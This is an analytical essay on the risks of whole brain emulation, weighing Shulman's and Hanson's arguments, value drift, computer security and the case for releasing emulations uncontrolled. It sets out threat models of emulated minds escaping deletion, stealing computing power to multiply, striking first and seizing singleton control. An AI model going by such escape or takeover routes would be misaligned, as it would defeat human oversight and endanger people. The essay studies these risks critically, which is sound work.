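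Emulations that value happiness could also compete without giving it up for good, by working as hard as their rivals while there was territory to win and pursuing happiness later. In a race to settle other galaxies, for example, instructions to create good lives on arrival would take up almost no room on a spacecraft. If carrying them slowed the spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The plan works only if the race eventually ends, and if the settlers stay patient and keep their values unchanged all the way. Computers help with the last condition, because they can correct errors in stored instructions far better than animals can correct errors in their genes. But the emulations living during the race would still give up their own leisure.

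### How copies could form a superorganism

Evolution has sometimes combined competing organisms into a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In 2010 Shulman argued that copies of emulations might similarly form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

An employer could restart a rested emulation from a saved state for every short task. For longer jobs, one copy could spend a week learning a client's business, and the operator could then save it and run fresh copies of that saved state to answer one question each. A group of copies could also improve its own training by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest to free their hardware. Some discoveries would work only on copies of the same mind, so a group that had run many such experiments would have a lead that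 its rivals couldn't easily steal.

All this involves deleting enormous numbers of emulations. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman thinks others would consent, for several reasons. Some philosophers believe that what matters in survival is psychological continuation, whatever it runs on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. The survey did not ask whether someone could survive through a twin who already existed, as a deleted worker would have to. Other people would give their lives for a country or a cause, and might die for it any number of times if another copy could take up their projects.

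Even a fairly selfish emulation would have a reason to spread this attitude. If emulation A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about what happens to both, A will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other.

Deletion also solves the problem of loyalty. Once the group had tested a saved state and trusted its motives, the group could run as many copies as it needed and delete each one before experience changed its values. Billions of copies could share the same motives and, for instance, all limit further copying to keep up the price of their labour, without courts having to enforce a patent.

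In a market where wages barely cover the rent, these advantages would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. One country could forbid superorganisms, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be rich enough to overpower its neighbours.

Shulman's war example shows another advantage of superorganisms. Two powers could each completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would face a nine in ten chance of death if they attacked, but for a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members is much like ordinary deletion. It could rebuild from a tenth of its former size in 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if its hardware doubled monthly, and it would have taken the enemy's resources. This assumes that enough factories,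 power stations and saved states survive, so retaliation that reliably destroyed them would deter a superorganism too.

Shulman concludes that competition would tend to make superorganisms the majority unless a singleton prevented it. A singleton is one decision-making power at the highest level in the world that can prevent challenges to itself. Superorganisms would also make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies made from one saved state, with perhaps one officer for each of the other residents, and replace each officer before its loyalty changed. The government could use these officers to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

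Rival superorganisms might build a singleton by agreement. Shulman imagines treaty inspectors working in teams with members from every side. Each inspector could raise the alarm alone. Their messages to the outside would be short and public, and the teams would regularly return to their saved states so that no country's secrets leaked out. Such a system could add members until it covered the world.

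He therefore thinks superorganisms make it more likely that someone with terrible values takes permanent control, but less likely that unlimited competition gradually destroys everything people care about. Since the first emulations might found these groups, he recommends choosing and testing them very carefully for good character.

### Hanson's case for contracts and property

In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that he thinks Shulman overrates shared values as a means of coordination. People cooperate every day despite having different values, and even those with identical values can cooperate badly if they lack information or can't agree on a plan. A commenter on the post adds that shared values may not help at all if everyone believes that the individual comes first. A superorganism needs its members to be willing to put the group's orders before their own lives.

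Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers have displaced them without anyone needing to share their values. Emulations would have an extra advantage because they could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep living. Competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, which requires much less than total devotion to a group.

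Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other minds from robbing or enslaving them. Hanson thinks that once they had a legal system for that, they could extend it to dealings among copies of the same mind with little extra effort. Keeping all those copies' values identical would probably take more effort.

His next objection concerns innovation. If every worker is a brief copy of one central mind, the group loses much of what its workers learn. There may be no easy way to merge the minds of a surgeon, an engineer and a negotiator who began as the same person, in which case the group would have to keep the copy with the best average performance, which might be worse at every job than a specialist. Demanding more loyalty might also weaken other traits, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have already been fitting human beings into loyal teams for a very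 long time.

Finally, Hanson argues that larger groups tend to share values less closely. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family, a family more than a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. Different parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and their values may change as they do. Values may not be stored in a small separate file that someone can check and restore, so finding and correcting differences could take a lot of work. Even if emulations found it worthwhile to share values more widely than people do, Hanson would expect somewhat larger groups than today's, not one group covering the world.

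The objection about innovation is strong against a group with only one saved state, but Shulman's argument doesn't require that there be only one. A group could keep hundreds of saved states for different trades, all descended from one trusted person. This would restore much of the lost skill but bring back the problem of drift, because specialists might change in other ways during the time it takes to learn a trade. The group would have to test each specialist's loyalty separately, which is the expense Hanson has in mind.

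Hanson's case for contracts works best where somebody can enforce them. An emulation may agree to end its life when its money runs out and then change its mind, and a landlord needs a court and police to hold it to the agreement. Such courts might not exist in an uncontrolled population, and they barely exist between hostile states today. A superorganism's members would keep such agreements without being forced, so Shulman's argument is strongest in the conditions that an uncontrolled release could create. Emulations might set up their own courts, though, which would make Hanson's contracts workable again.

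The evidence on group size favours Hanson, although it comes entirely from creatures that can't copy themselves. Hanson also expects large alliances of copies. In *The Age of Em*, he predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of the copies of one original, and that clans would trust their members more than people now trust their families. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. He and Shulman therefore agree that copies would form strong groups, but disagree about whether those groups would keep merging until only one was left. Shulman makes a more convincing case that this is possible than that it is likely.

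### Searching for a better brain

Selection could have much larger effects once emulations began to alter themselves. A laboratory or a lone emulation could make random edits to copies, test their intelligence, and start the next round from those that scored best. Breeders improved cattle in a similar way without knowing genetics. If each generation were better at running the search than the last, intelligence might rise very fast, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

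Experts disagree about how much a blind search could achieve. Hanson expects it to find only a limited set of useful adjustments, because brains are so poorly understood. But brains tolerate a good deal of damage, which gives a search more chances to find a useful change. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half of their cerebral cortex. Electrical stimulation also seems to improve performance on some narrow tasks. Nobody knows whether many small gains would add up to a much more intelligent mind.

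Such a search would also change values, since it would keep any traits that came with high scores. If each generation's values shift by a distance d in a random direction, 100 generations move them about 10d, because random shifts partly cancel out. If higher scores consistently go with, say, less concern for others, the shifts all point the same way and add up to 100d. Testers might notice a large change in one generation, but they could easily miss a small change repeated over 100 generations.

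The people running the search might be badly placed to notice. The first volunteers for scanning would tend to be people who accept great risks, and anyone horrified by the many broken minds that a random search creates would refuse to take part. Guarding human values would then fall to people selected, in effect, for tolerating both the risks and the broken minds.

The harm from a small change in values depends on which values change. A mind that cares slightly more about knowledge and slightly less about beauty might still build a world with plenty of both, especially if it became powerful enough to provide nearly as much of each as anyone could want. A mind that lost compassion but kept ambition and cruelty might build something worse than an empty world. An intelligence explosion that began with emulations could have many outcomes between the best and the worst, because it would start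 from human values and might keep some of them. It could also end worse than extinction, because humans already have a capacity for malice.

One remedy is to go slowly, pausing after each improvement so that the cleverer emulations can study what changed and design better tests before the next round. Suppose the first generation's values drift by d, and the pauses cut the drift in each later generation to 90 per cent of that in the one before. The total drift is then d + 0.9d + 0.81d and so on, which never exceeds 10d even if every step points the same way. Without the pauses, 50 steps in the same direction would move the group's values by 50d. In the best case, the emulations would eventually understand their own minds well enough to improve them with almost no drift.

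A more cautious version would stop the search early. The project would produce emulations somewhat more intelligent than any human, stop altering them, and set them to work designing safe AI from first principles. These emulations would have drifted less, but they would also have less intelligence to apply to a very hard problem.

Testing naturally slows the search, because a mind has to attempt difficult work before anyone can tell whether it has become better at it. If a proper test takes a month of an emulation's own time, running the emulation 100 times faster cuts the wait to about seven hours, but other emulations running at the same speed still experience a full month in which to watch what is happening. That would help only if someone trustworthy were watching and could intervene.

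A project that went slowly would lose to faster competitors. Suppose each generation raises productivity by 5 per cent. After four years, a careful group that takes a year over each generation would be 22 per cent more productive, while a careless group that takes a month would be more than ten times as productive. Where wages barely cover the rent on hardware, the careful group would have lost its hardware long before then. Shulman similarly argues that once a few groups adopt changes that raise output at some risk of insanity or altered values, the rest must follow or go out of business.

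Slow improvement therefore requires everyone able to alter emulations to slow down together. Regulation could achieve this if it covered every country with the technology. io9 reports Hanson's view that otherwise the few countries that let emulations in quickly would soon dominate the world, and cautious countries would lose out. *The Age of Em* says strong global coordination could restrict copying, but only with strong surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage. Alterations would be even harder to police, because an inspector can count copies more easily than check whether their minds have been changed.

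A monopoly would avoid the race because the technology's only owner would have no rivals. It could also choose its first volunteers more carefully than a laboratory in a hurry. But it could staff a government with copies made from one saved state and put its own values beyond challenge. Competition makes accidents more likely, so people who mainly fear accidents have reason to prefer a monopoly, while those who mainly fear tyranny have reason to prefer several competing groups. Either way, somebody would have to keep others from getting the technology, and one stolen copy of the emulator software and a saved state could be enough to restart the race.

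## Computer security and the open release of emulation technology

A thief who stole a saved state would still need a computer to run it on, and so would an emulation that wanted more copies of itself. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders win contests for control of computers. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor cycles, the basic steps of computing, but that its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if cycles are easy to steal. Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Sandberg had co-written the Oxford workshop's report.

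They also draw three tentative conclusions about research. Emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They think, less firmly, that it may also be safer if laboratories scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Developing the technology openly would make it safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if they cannot.

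### Stolen computing power as a means of reproduction

An emulation that respects property has to earn or borrow the rent for each new copy. Once competition has pushed wages close to the rent, it has little left for expansion. An emulation that could take over machines would pay no rent on them, so it could multiply even if nobody would hire it or it faced eviction.

In a simple model, owners can enforce their ownership despite some continuing theft if they recover machines faster than emulations take them. Suppose each copy steals enough hardware every week for b new copies, while owners recover the machines running a fraction d of the existing ones. The population then changes by a factor of 1 + b − d each week. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, it doubles about every seven weeks and grows a thousandfold in about 17 months. If owners raise d to 0.3, a thousand copies dwindle to one in about 15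 months. Faster emulations would make enforcement harder, because an emulation running ten times faster could make ten times as many attempts in a week, while human defenders would respond no faster than before.

People already steal computing power on a large scale. *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes criminal networks that had taken over parts of tens of thousands of computers, and in some cases millions. An emulation would run better on stolen time in a data centre than on scattered home computers, because signals between distant machines would slow its thinking.

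Criminals also steal computing power to produce cryptocurrency. The Economist (2026) reports that Google introduced a programme in 2023 to give certain victims on its cloud service up to $1 million in credits for a year's losses. At the $18,000 annual rent in the earlier example, $1 million would run 55 emulations for a year. Emulations would also make theft more tempting, since each stolen machine could do a skilled worker's job.

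### Politics with and without enforceable ownership

Where owners keep control of their machines, a hostile emulation has to find an employer or a backer. Governments can tax or limit copying by supervising the firms that own the hardware, and courts can order a machine switched off to enforce the contracts that Hanson favours.

Peaceful competition could still leave one type of emulation owning everything, a risk Eckersley raised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He also expected money to buy power more directly than it does now. Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation, because people are hard to manage. Even if property were secure, an emulation with a thousand times more resources could make a thousand times as many copies, all working towards the same goal.

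When computers are easy to steal, a group's strength depends on how many it can seize and hold. According to a thread on a science-fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one scenario in Eckersley and Sandberg's paper is called "The Attacker Always Wins". In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley said that emulations with reason to fear a rival group may have an incentive to attack first, and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly.

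Suppose two groups run 1,000 copies each, and every week a group can seize enough of its rival's hardware to run one new copy for every ten it already has. If both attack at the same time, they stay level. If one attacks a week before the other responds, it leads by 1,100 to 900, and the gap then grows by a fifth each week even though the victim is fighting back. The victim has nothing left within another 13 weeks. A defence that stayed equally strong as the attackers multiplied would prevent this, but a group that doubted its defences would be afraid to hold off attacking.

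Governments would face the same pressure. A country that lost a data centre would lose defenders and give its enemy more attackers, so it might prefer to destroy the building. ORF (2026), an Indian think tank, adds that emulated military decision-makers could shorten the time available for decisions, and that running identical minds in many places would make it harder to tell who was responsible. A government might then retaliate against the wrong country.

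### Whether an earlier arrival would be safer

If the price of computing halves every two years, a ten-year delay lets the same budget run 32 times as many emulations, or one emulation 32 times as fast. Emulations developed without that delay would therefore be few, expensive and perhaps slower than people, so governments would have time to learn from the first dozen before there were a million.

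Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, offers a way to examine this reasoning. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one it drew at random how much detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future course of computing prices, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

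T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

In Sandberg's model, half of the futures that reach emulation do so before 2064. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses, so the model is more useful for comparing routes than for predicting a date.

| Last requirement to be met | Share of futures | Emulations that $1 million can run on arrival | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
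| Hardware | 56% | Between 0.001 and 1 | Long warning, as laboratories emulate smaller animals first |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions, and in extreme cases 10^16 or more | A sudden breakthrough after years of little apparent progress |
| Scanning | 8% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions, and in extreme cases 10^16 or more | Many copies made from few brains |

The shares depend heavily on the data. When Sandberg used a different history of computing prices, hardware came last in only 32 per cent of futures and neuroscience in 51 per cent.

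Emulation could arrive early and still bring sudden change. In the model, it tends to arrive earlier when hardware is not the last requirement to be met, and there may then already be enough computers to run many copies. The change is gradual when hardware is still scarce as emulation arrives. Faster progress in scanning and neuroscience helps keep the change gradual because it leaves less time for spare computing power to build up. It would help much less if computers stopped improving before neuroscience was ready, a possibility Eckersley also raised in 2015.

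Early emulations might also be easier to police because they would use so much electricity. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation needs far more power than a brain, and in some it needs more electricity than the world produced when he wrote. Thieves would struggle to hide that much power use. The Economist reports that security firms already look for suspicious patterns in electricity use. If emulation arrived late, after computers had become very efficient, stolen copies would be harder to find.

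But waiting could also give engineers time to secure host computers and psychologists time to learn how to test an emulation's character. An early emulation on slow, easily stolen machines might be more dangerous than a later one on fast machines that nobody could steal. The case for speed depends on computing power growing faster than people's ability to control it.

AI companies have greatly increased the supply of computing power since 2014. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 simple operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 could run about 100 emulations at human speed on Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, if brain models used the chips efficiently. On their highest estimate, the whole cluster would run one emulation at a hundred-thousandth of human speed. Hardware may no longer be the bottleneck, or it may remain one for decades, depending on how much detail an emulation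 needs.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, and that most of their value lies in a world where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. If chips kept improving during the moratorium, emulations would arrive when hardware was already plentiful, which is what Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid. A moratorium that also limited chip production would reduce that risk.

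### Scanning brains before anyone can run them

If scanning became cheap before anyone knew how to turn a scan into a working mind, laboratories could build up a library of scanned brains. Once neuroscience caught up, they could start emulations of hundreds of different people at about the same time. If scanning came last, the first successful scan might supply every copy. Eckersley's list of risks includes people with dangerous personalities, such as sociopaths, gaining power through emulation. If many people were emulated at once, such a person's copies would face others with the same advantages.

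This variety might not last. Suppose one line multiplies 10 per cent faster per round of copying than all the others. It makes up half the population after 15 rounds if it starts as one of five equal lines, and after 73 if it starts as one of 1,000. With one round a week, the larger library delays the takeover by a little over a year. The delay would be useful only if somebody could limit copying during that time.

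A library would also need donors willing to trust strangers to treat them well decades later. The library's owner would decide whom to run, and an owner who ran only the most profitable person would have no more variety than a laboratory with a single scan.

Scanning brains early also conflicts with the hope for gradual change. If laboratories can scan brains long before they understand them, neuroscience may well be the last requirement to be met, which in Sandberg's model can lead to sudden breakthroughs and a large surplus of computing power. The first emulations would be varied, but there could be millions of them within weeks. Variety and gradual change could be combined if scanning came first, neuroscience second and affordable hardware last.

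Researchers may be able to influence that order. Alstott (2014) argues that researchers can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts, and can then direct their effort to the technologies causing them. Sandberg is less hopeful about neuroscience. He thinks nobody can estimate how long it will take to interpret a scan until researchers know what kind of problem it is, and that by then the estimate will be too late to be useful.

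### Why openness depends on secure computers

If a laboratory published its emulator code, outsiders could look for faults in it, including hidden changes to the minds it ran. Other groups could also make emulations, so the laboratory would be less likely to gain a long monopoly. Eckersley warned in 2015 that private AI development at large companies could similarly concentrate power in a few hands. If computers were secure, each new group could run only as many emulations as its own hardware allowed, but if they were insecure, the published code would also help thieves use stolen machines and scans.

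Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to think that computers could be made secure enough, and so tentatively favoured open science and open-source software. One such reason, which Peterson, Miller and Duettmann give in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, is that most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One of these techniques is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has been explicitly given access to. The main obstacle is that an industry worth trillions of dollars has already built its software on less secure foundations.

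Peterson and colleagues hope that secure systems can grow up inside existing ones and gradually replace them, much as personal computers complemented mainframes before displacing them. They doubt that a disaster would speed this up, because they expect frightened organisations to spend more on familiar methods that do not work. Eckersley described a similar problem in 2015. Engineers could build computers that kept data encrypted at every stage, but nobody did because such machines were less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypted data while sending it but not while processing it. An emulation is processed for as long as it runs, so it would be exposed the whole time. The first emulations might therefore run on insecure hosts even if secure ones were possible.

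Openness would also increase the number of hosts that need protection. Suppose each host has a 1 per cent chance per year of having an emulation stolen, independently of the others. A single laboratory would probably go decades without a theft. With 500 hosts, the chance of at least one theft in the first year is above 99 per cent. Security at the worst-run sites would matter more than average security.

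Open code would not necessarily prevent a concentration of power, because running emulations also requires hardware. If a few companies owned most of the world's computers, they could run most of the emulations whether or not the code was secret.

Another objection to open release is that AI developers might exploit partial emulations, because an open project would publish each useful part as it was finished. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that secrecy might be more practical if another group had already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms, because the emulation project could then be short enough to keep secret.

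### Whether owners can still defend their machines

Schneier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018) said that attackers had long had the advantage on the internet, and that AI might change this. Later work has not settled whether it will. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects of AI and finds that some will help defenders and others will hinder them. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI proves reliable and they keep up with newly discovered weaknesses, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), technical problems with AI favour attackers, who have less to lose when a system fails, especially if they do not mind collateral damage. An emulation facing deletion might likewise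 have little to lose and not mind collateral damage.

The Economist's account of cryptocurrency thieves in 2026 describes a continuing arms race in which defenders add AI to their detection tools as the thieves' software becomes harder to spot. Theft of computing power is common, but owners keep control of most of their machines, so ownership is still enforceable in the sense that matters here. It is much less certain that owners could keep control against skilled emulations. A well-guarded data centre might be defensible even if millions of neglected computers were not, so the favourable outcome looks most plausible while emulations still need a data centre to run.

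A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* suggests that a highly competent AI could fairly easily hack or enslave an emulation. If such AI arrived before emulations, they would need protection from it as well as from human thieves and one another.

### Publishing code, scans or a running emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness concerns scientific methods and software, and it is much weaker as a case for publishing brain scans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that an emulation needs both a working model and a scan that supplies the connections of a particular brain. Someone who downloads only the code must still obtain a scan, and scanning a human brain would require a large physical installation that inspectors could look for.

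Publishing the code would make it more important to protect scans. Suppose a thief has a one in ten chance of stealing the code and, independently, a one in ten chance of stealing a scan. The thief needs both to run the scanned person, so the chance of success is one in a hundred. Publishing the code would raise it to one in ten.

A published scan might do no harm for years, but once code to run it was available, it would expose the person scanned as fully as a published saved state would, and nobody could recall the file. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports Sandberg's warning that digital minds could be copied illegally, and that people may dispute who owns a brain scan. Thieves could also steal a scan and store it until the code existed, so a library of scans would need protection against future attackers from the first scan onward.

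A running emulation, once released, can look for hardware on its own behalf. If ownership of computers can be enforced, the emulation can use only what it earns, borrows or is given, which limits it even without a supervisor. If ownership cannot be enforced, the emulation can run extra copies on stolen machines. A copying quota then does little to limit it, and its release is uncontrolled in practice, whatever conditions its makers attached.

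A project could publish its code for inspection while keeping its scans offline and its emulations confined. It could relax these restrictions later if computers proved secure enough, but it could not restore them after publishing the scans or releasing the emulations, even if computers proved insecure.

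## Whether human origin makes an uncontrolled emulation safe enough

Some people would accept the risk of releasing an emulation because it began as a human being. They are less afraid of a person who can run fast and make copies than of an artificial mind that cares nothing for people. Supporters usually make the claims behind this view separately, but together they form an argument for release:

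1. An emulation starts with human values.
2. Human beings mostly care whether other human beings live.
3. The realistic alternative is an artificial mind that has inherited no such values.
4. Therefore, a released emulation is the better risk.

Premise 1 fails at once for a low-fidelity emulation, so the argument needs a faithful copy to begin with.

### Caring about the original

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) defends the first two premises in detail. Alignment here means that one mind wants what another mind wants. The post argues that if a laboratory scanned someone's brain and ran a faster copy, the copy would be more capable than the original but have closely matching aims. It predicts that an emulation of its author would still feel attached to the original, and that both would want to protect the same family and prevent the same disasters.

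The post defines "weak upload sufficiency" as the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. In its test case, a laboratory emulates a randomly chosen, psychologically normal woman, and the emulation becomes a singleton with a comfortable virtual home and secure hardware. The author expects the emulation to protect the woman, remove dangers to her and try to improve her life. On this view, if the emulation later built a smarter successor that killed her, it would have done so by mistake.

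The author is confident of this, mainly because they have never seen a solid argument against it. Even if it is true, it protects only one person. The other eight billion people are safe only if the emulation cares about them too, which is what premise 2 claims. And if the scan destroys the brain, there is no living original left to protect. The post avoids this problem because its emulation would learn from a living person.

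Caring a little may not be enough either. Many people care a little about wild animals but still clear forests for farmland. In reply to a critic, the post's author concedes a similar point, noting that factory farming exists alongside laws against animal cruelty. Emulations that wanted land and electricity for more computers might cause the deaths of biological people even if they regretted those deaths.

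Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* makes an economic version of this objection to premise 2. It argues that such clever emulations should be able to take the investment income that Hanson expects biological people to live on, and that these people would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. Hanson argues that emulations would need property rights themselves, but even then they could protect one another's property without protecting everyone's, as many human societies have done.

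The post also defines "strong upload sufficiency", the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, to the point that an emulation could act purely as the agent of its original's wishes. The author thinks this is roughly true of some people but not all. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. Even without mistreatment, an emulation would tend to drift from its original unless someone took steps to prevent it.

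### Whether any other mind could do as well

Premise 3 is that the alternative has no human inheritance. The post supports it with two claims about necessity. One, "weak upload necessity", is that it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of that person is at its centre, whether or not the builders intended one. For example, an AI might learn what a woman wants by watching her and working with her. To predict her wishes across thousands of unfamiliar tasks, it may need a model of her so detailed that it amounts to an emulation.

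"Strong upload necessity" is the claim that nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. The author finds this plausible because people's values often refer to the people who hold them. For example, the author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if a machine solved them instead. An emulation could take on that wish more easily than an unrelated machine could.

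But an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being dangerous. A machine that protected everyone but never understood the appeal of mathematics would fail the post's test and still be safe to live with. The author considers altruists, parents and close friends as possible counterexamples. They reply that altruists usually care more about themselves than about others, that parents shape their children's values to match their own, and that friends rely on detailed mental models of each other. These replies may defend the claim about perfect alignment, but most people already live safely among others who are not copies of them.

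The case for release depends mainly on whether human origin is enough to make an emulation safe. Even if an emulation were the only mind that could be perfectly aligned with one person, everyone else might have good reason to fear that person. The post doesn't claim otherwise. It rejects the idea of shared "human values" and proposes aligning each artificial mind with one individual.

Premise 3 also leaves out some alternatives. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the principles of the brain (neuromorphic AI), and emulating a particular brain. People could also keep an emulation confined, or delay all three. They have to choose between a released emulation and an alien mind only if somebody is about to build the alien mind and releasing the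 emulation would stop them.

### Copying a brain or learning to imitate one

In 2023 a researcher known as davidad presented a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. He aimed to run emulations of AI safety researchers much faster than human speed, hoping that minds of human origin would be easier to trust than a language model. He discussed the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

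davidad's estimate of the imaging cost starts from a human central nervous system of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Technicians would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, so that microscopes using visible light could pick out fine detail. It would then fill 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope can image about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. X-ray beams from particle accelerators might do the job for $3 billion, but they would struggle to distinguish the many proteins that determine how a neuron responds.

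The discussion also covered the cheaper option of training a large AI model to predict a brain's activity. Thiergart worried that such a model might imitate a person without working like one inside, and davidad preferred a scan because it would capture the mechanism. Sandberg added that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in recognisably human ways. All three points support premise 1 for a faithful copy of a brain, but they support it much less for an imitation.

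*Alignment as uploading with more steps* nevertheless proposes imitation, and calls the question of how to learn an emulation the crux. The post takes the main difficulty from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A program can behave like a particular woman by simulating her once per action, but to predict her it has to estimate how likely each possible action is, which could take thousands of simulations. Predicting her is therefore harder than being her, and training a program to predict her well might produce something smarter than she is, like an alien actress who plays her part and whose goals nobody knows.

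The proposed remedy is to make prediction easier. The program would receive recordings from the woman's brain as she acted, then older and older recordings as training went on, until it no longer needed recent ones. The builders would start with an untrained network so that, if the method failed, the result would probably not be much smarter than she was. The post presents this as a sketch and reports no experiment.

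By the time of the discussion, davidad had stopped pursuing emulation. He wrote in the comments that an emulation made by any process he knew of probably could not learn or form memories. He thought that even one that could learn would not save the world. Another commenter guessed that unimproved safety researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding answer that did not work, and that everyone would die.

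Byrnes (2023) responded a day later in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without first understanding how it works. The later survey by Zanichelli and colleagues also suggests the total cost would be far higher than davidad's $120 billion, which covered only microscopes.

### Cruel people, and how many people to emulate

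One objection to premise 2 is that some people are cruel or fanatical, and a faithful scan would copy those traits. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The commenter also describes ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to found communities that allowed no dissent.

One reply is that a project should emulate more than ten people once it has tested the technology well, and perhaps eventually everyone. If some emulations turned out to be dangerous, the others could work together to enforce rules, as people do now.

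Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten would abuse great power, and that the project chooses people independently of one another. If it emulates one person, the chance of a dangerous emulation is 10 per cent. If it emulates eleven, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 69 per cent, but the chance that most are dangerous is only about 0.03 per cent. Eleven people are therefore much safer than one if a majority can restrain a minority, and much more dangerous if a single emulation can do irreparable harm. Which of these is true depends largely on whether defenders can beat attackers in contests over computers. For the majority to restrain the minority, the eleven would also need to have roughly equal numbers of copies, and nothing would ensure that after an uncontrolled release.

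Careful selection could lower the risk from each person. The author suggests choosing the first few groups for their skill in philosophy, to make them less likely to make a mistaken view permanent. Another commenter objects that such a group would contain far more atheists than the general population, and that many people would oppose giving it power. The commenter also asks why the first group would emulate anybody else once it was in charge. The author answers that they would probably emulate many like-minded people next and would not try to become a singleton. Even if this answer is sincere, everyone left out would have to rely on the good intentions of the people chosen first.

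The plan to emulate many people also changes what its supporters are defending. If the emulations police one another well enough to limit one another's behaviour, their release is no longer uncontrolled. The reply makes a reasonable case for a society of emulations with working laws, but it gives little support to releasing emulations where no such laws exist.

### What power and isolation do to a person

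Premise 1 describes the values an emulation starts with, but the emulation might not keep them. People learn to behave well among others who can refuse to deal with them, punish them or leave. A released emulation with thousands of copies might need nobody's cooperation. One critic of the post argues that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that emulation would allow larger differences than ever. The critic also says that governments might not protect emulations on private servers for long, because people trapped there could never rise up against a government that neglected them.

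The author replies that nobody can predict a world of emulations in such detail, and that many people would work on a plan if the technology seemed close. Both points are fair, but neither supports uncontrolled release. If the outcome is hard to predict, that is a reason to keep the ability to intervene, and a plan for preventing abuse would have to include some controls.

Speed could isolate an emulation even from people who wished it well. At 10,000 times human speed, it would experience a week while a biological person spent one minute answering it. The post's author accepts that running one emulation that much faster than everything around it could drive it insane. The company of other emulations running at the same speed might keep it sane, but it might then come to care mostly about them, since it would hardly ever talk to anyone else.

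Another commenter says that their values have changed over the past ten years and that a faster copy would quickly diverge from them. The author answers that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and that they still feel protective towards their own younger self. The commenter is unconvinced, and guesses that about 70 per cent of this approval arises only because people judge the changes by their current values. Another 20 per cent might be justification after the event, leaving 10 per cent for changes the younger self would have welcomed. These figures are impressions, but the doubt is reasonable. Affection for a younger self is also weak evidence about how an emulation would treat biological people, because people don't compete with their younger selves for land or electricity.

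### Rivals that abandon the human design

Even if the first emulations kept their values, they might lose to minds that never had those values. The same commenter who worries about cruel people imagines one company that employs only emulations and a rival that builds custom minds. The rival's minds can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. They can also split into several parts and merge again, and write complex software at the first attempt. If the rival wins, premise 1 won't be true of the minds that end up in charge, even if it was true of the first emulations.

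According to the post, the first company could still win. Regulators might ban reckless changes to minds. Emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing their values, and then win because careful companies had started with slightly more resources. They might become intelligent enough to coordinate after companies had lost much of their power. Or a small team of early emulations might take some decisive action that removed the danger.

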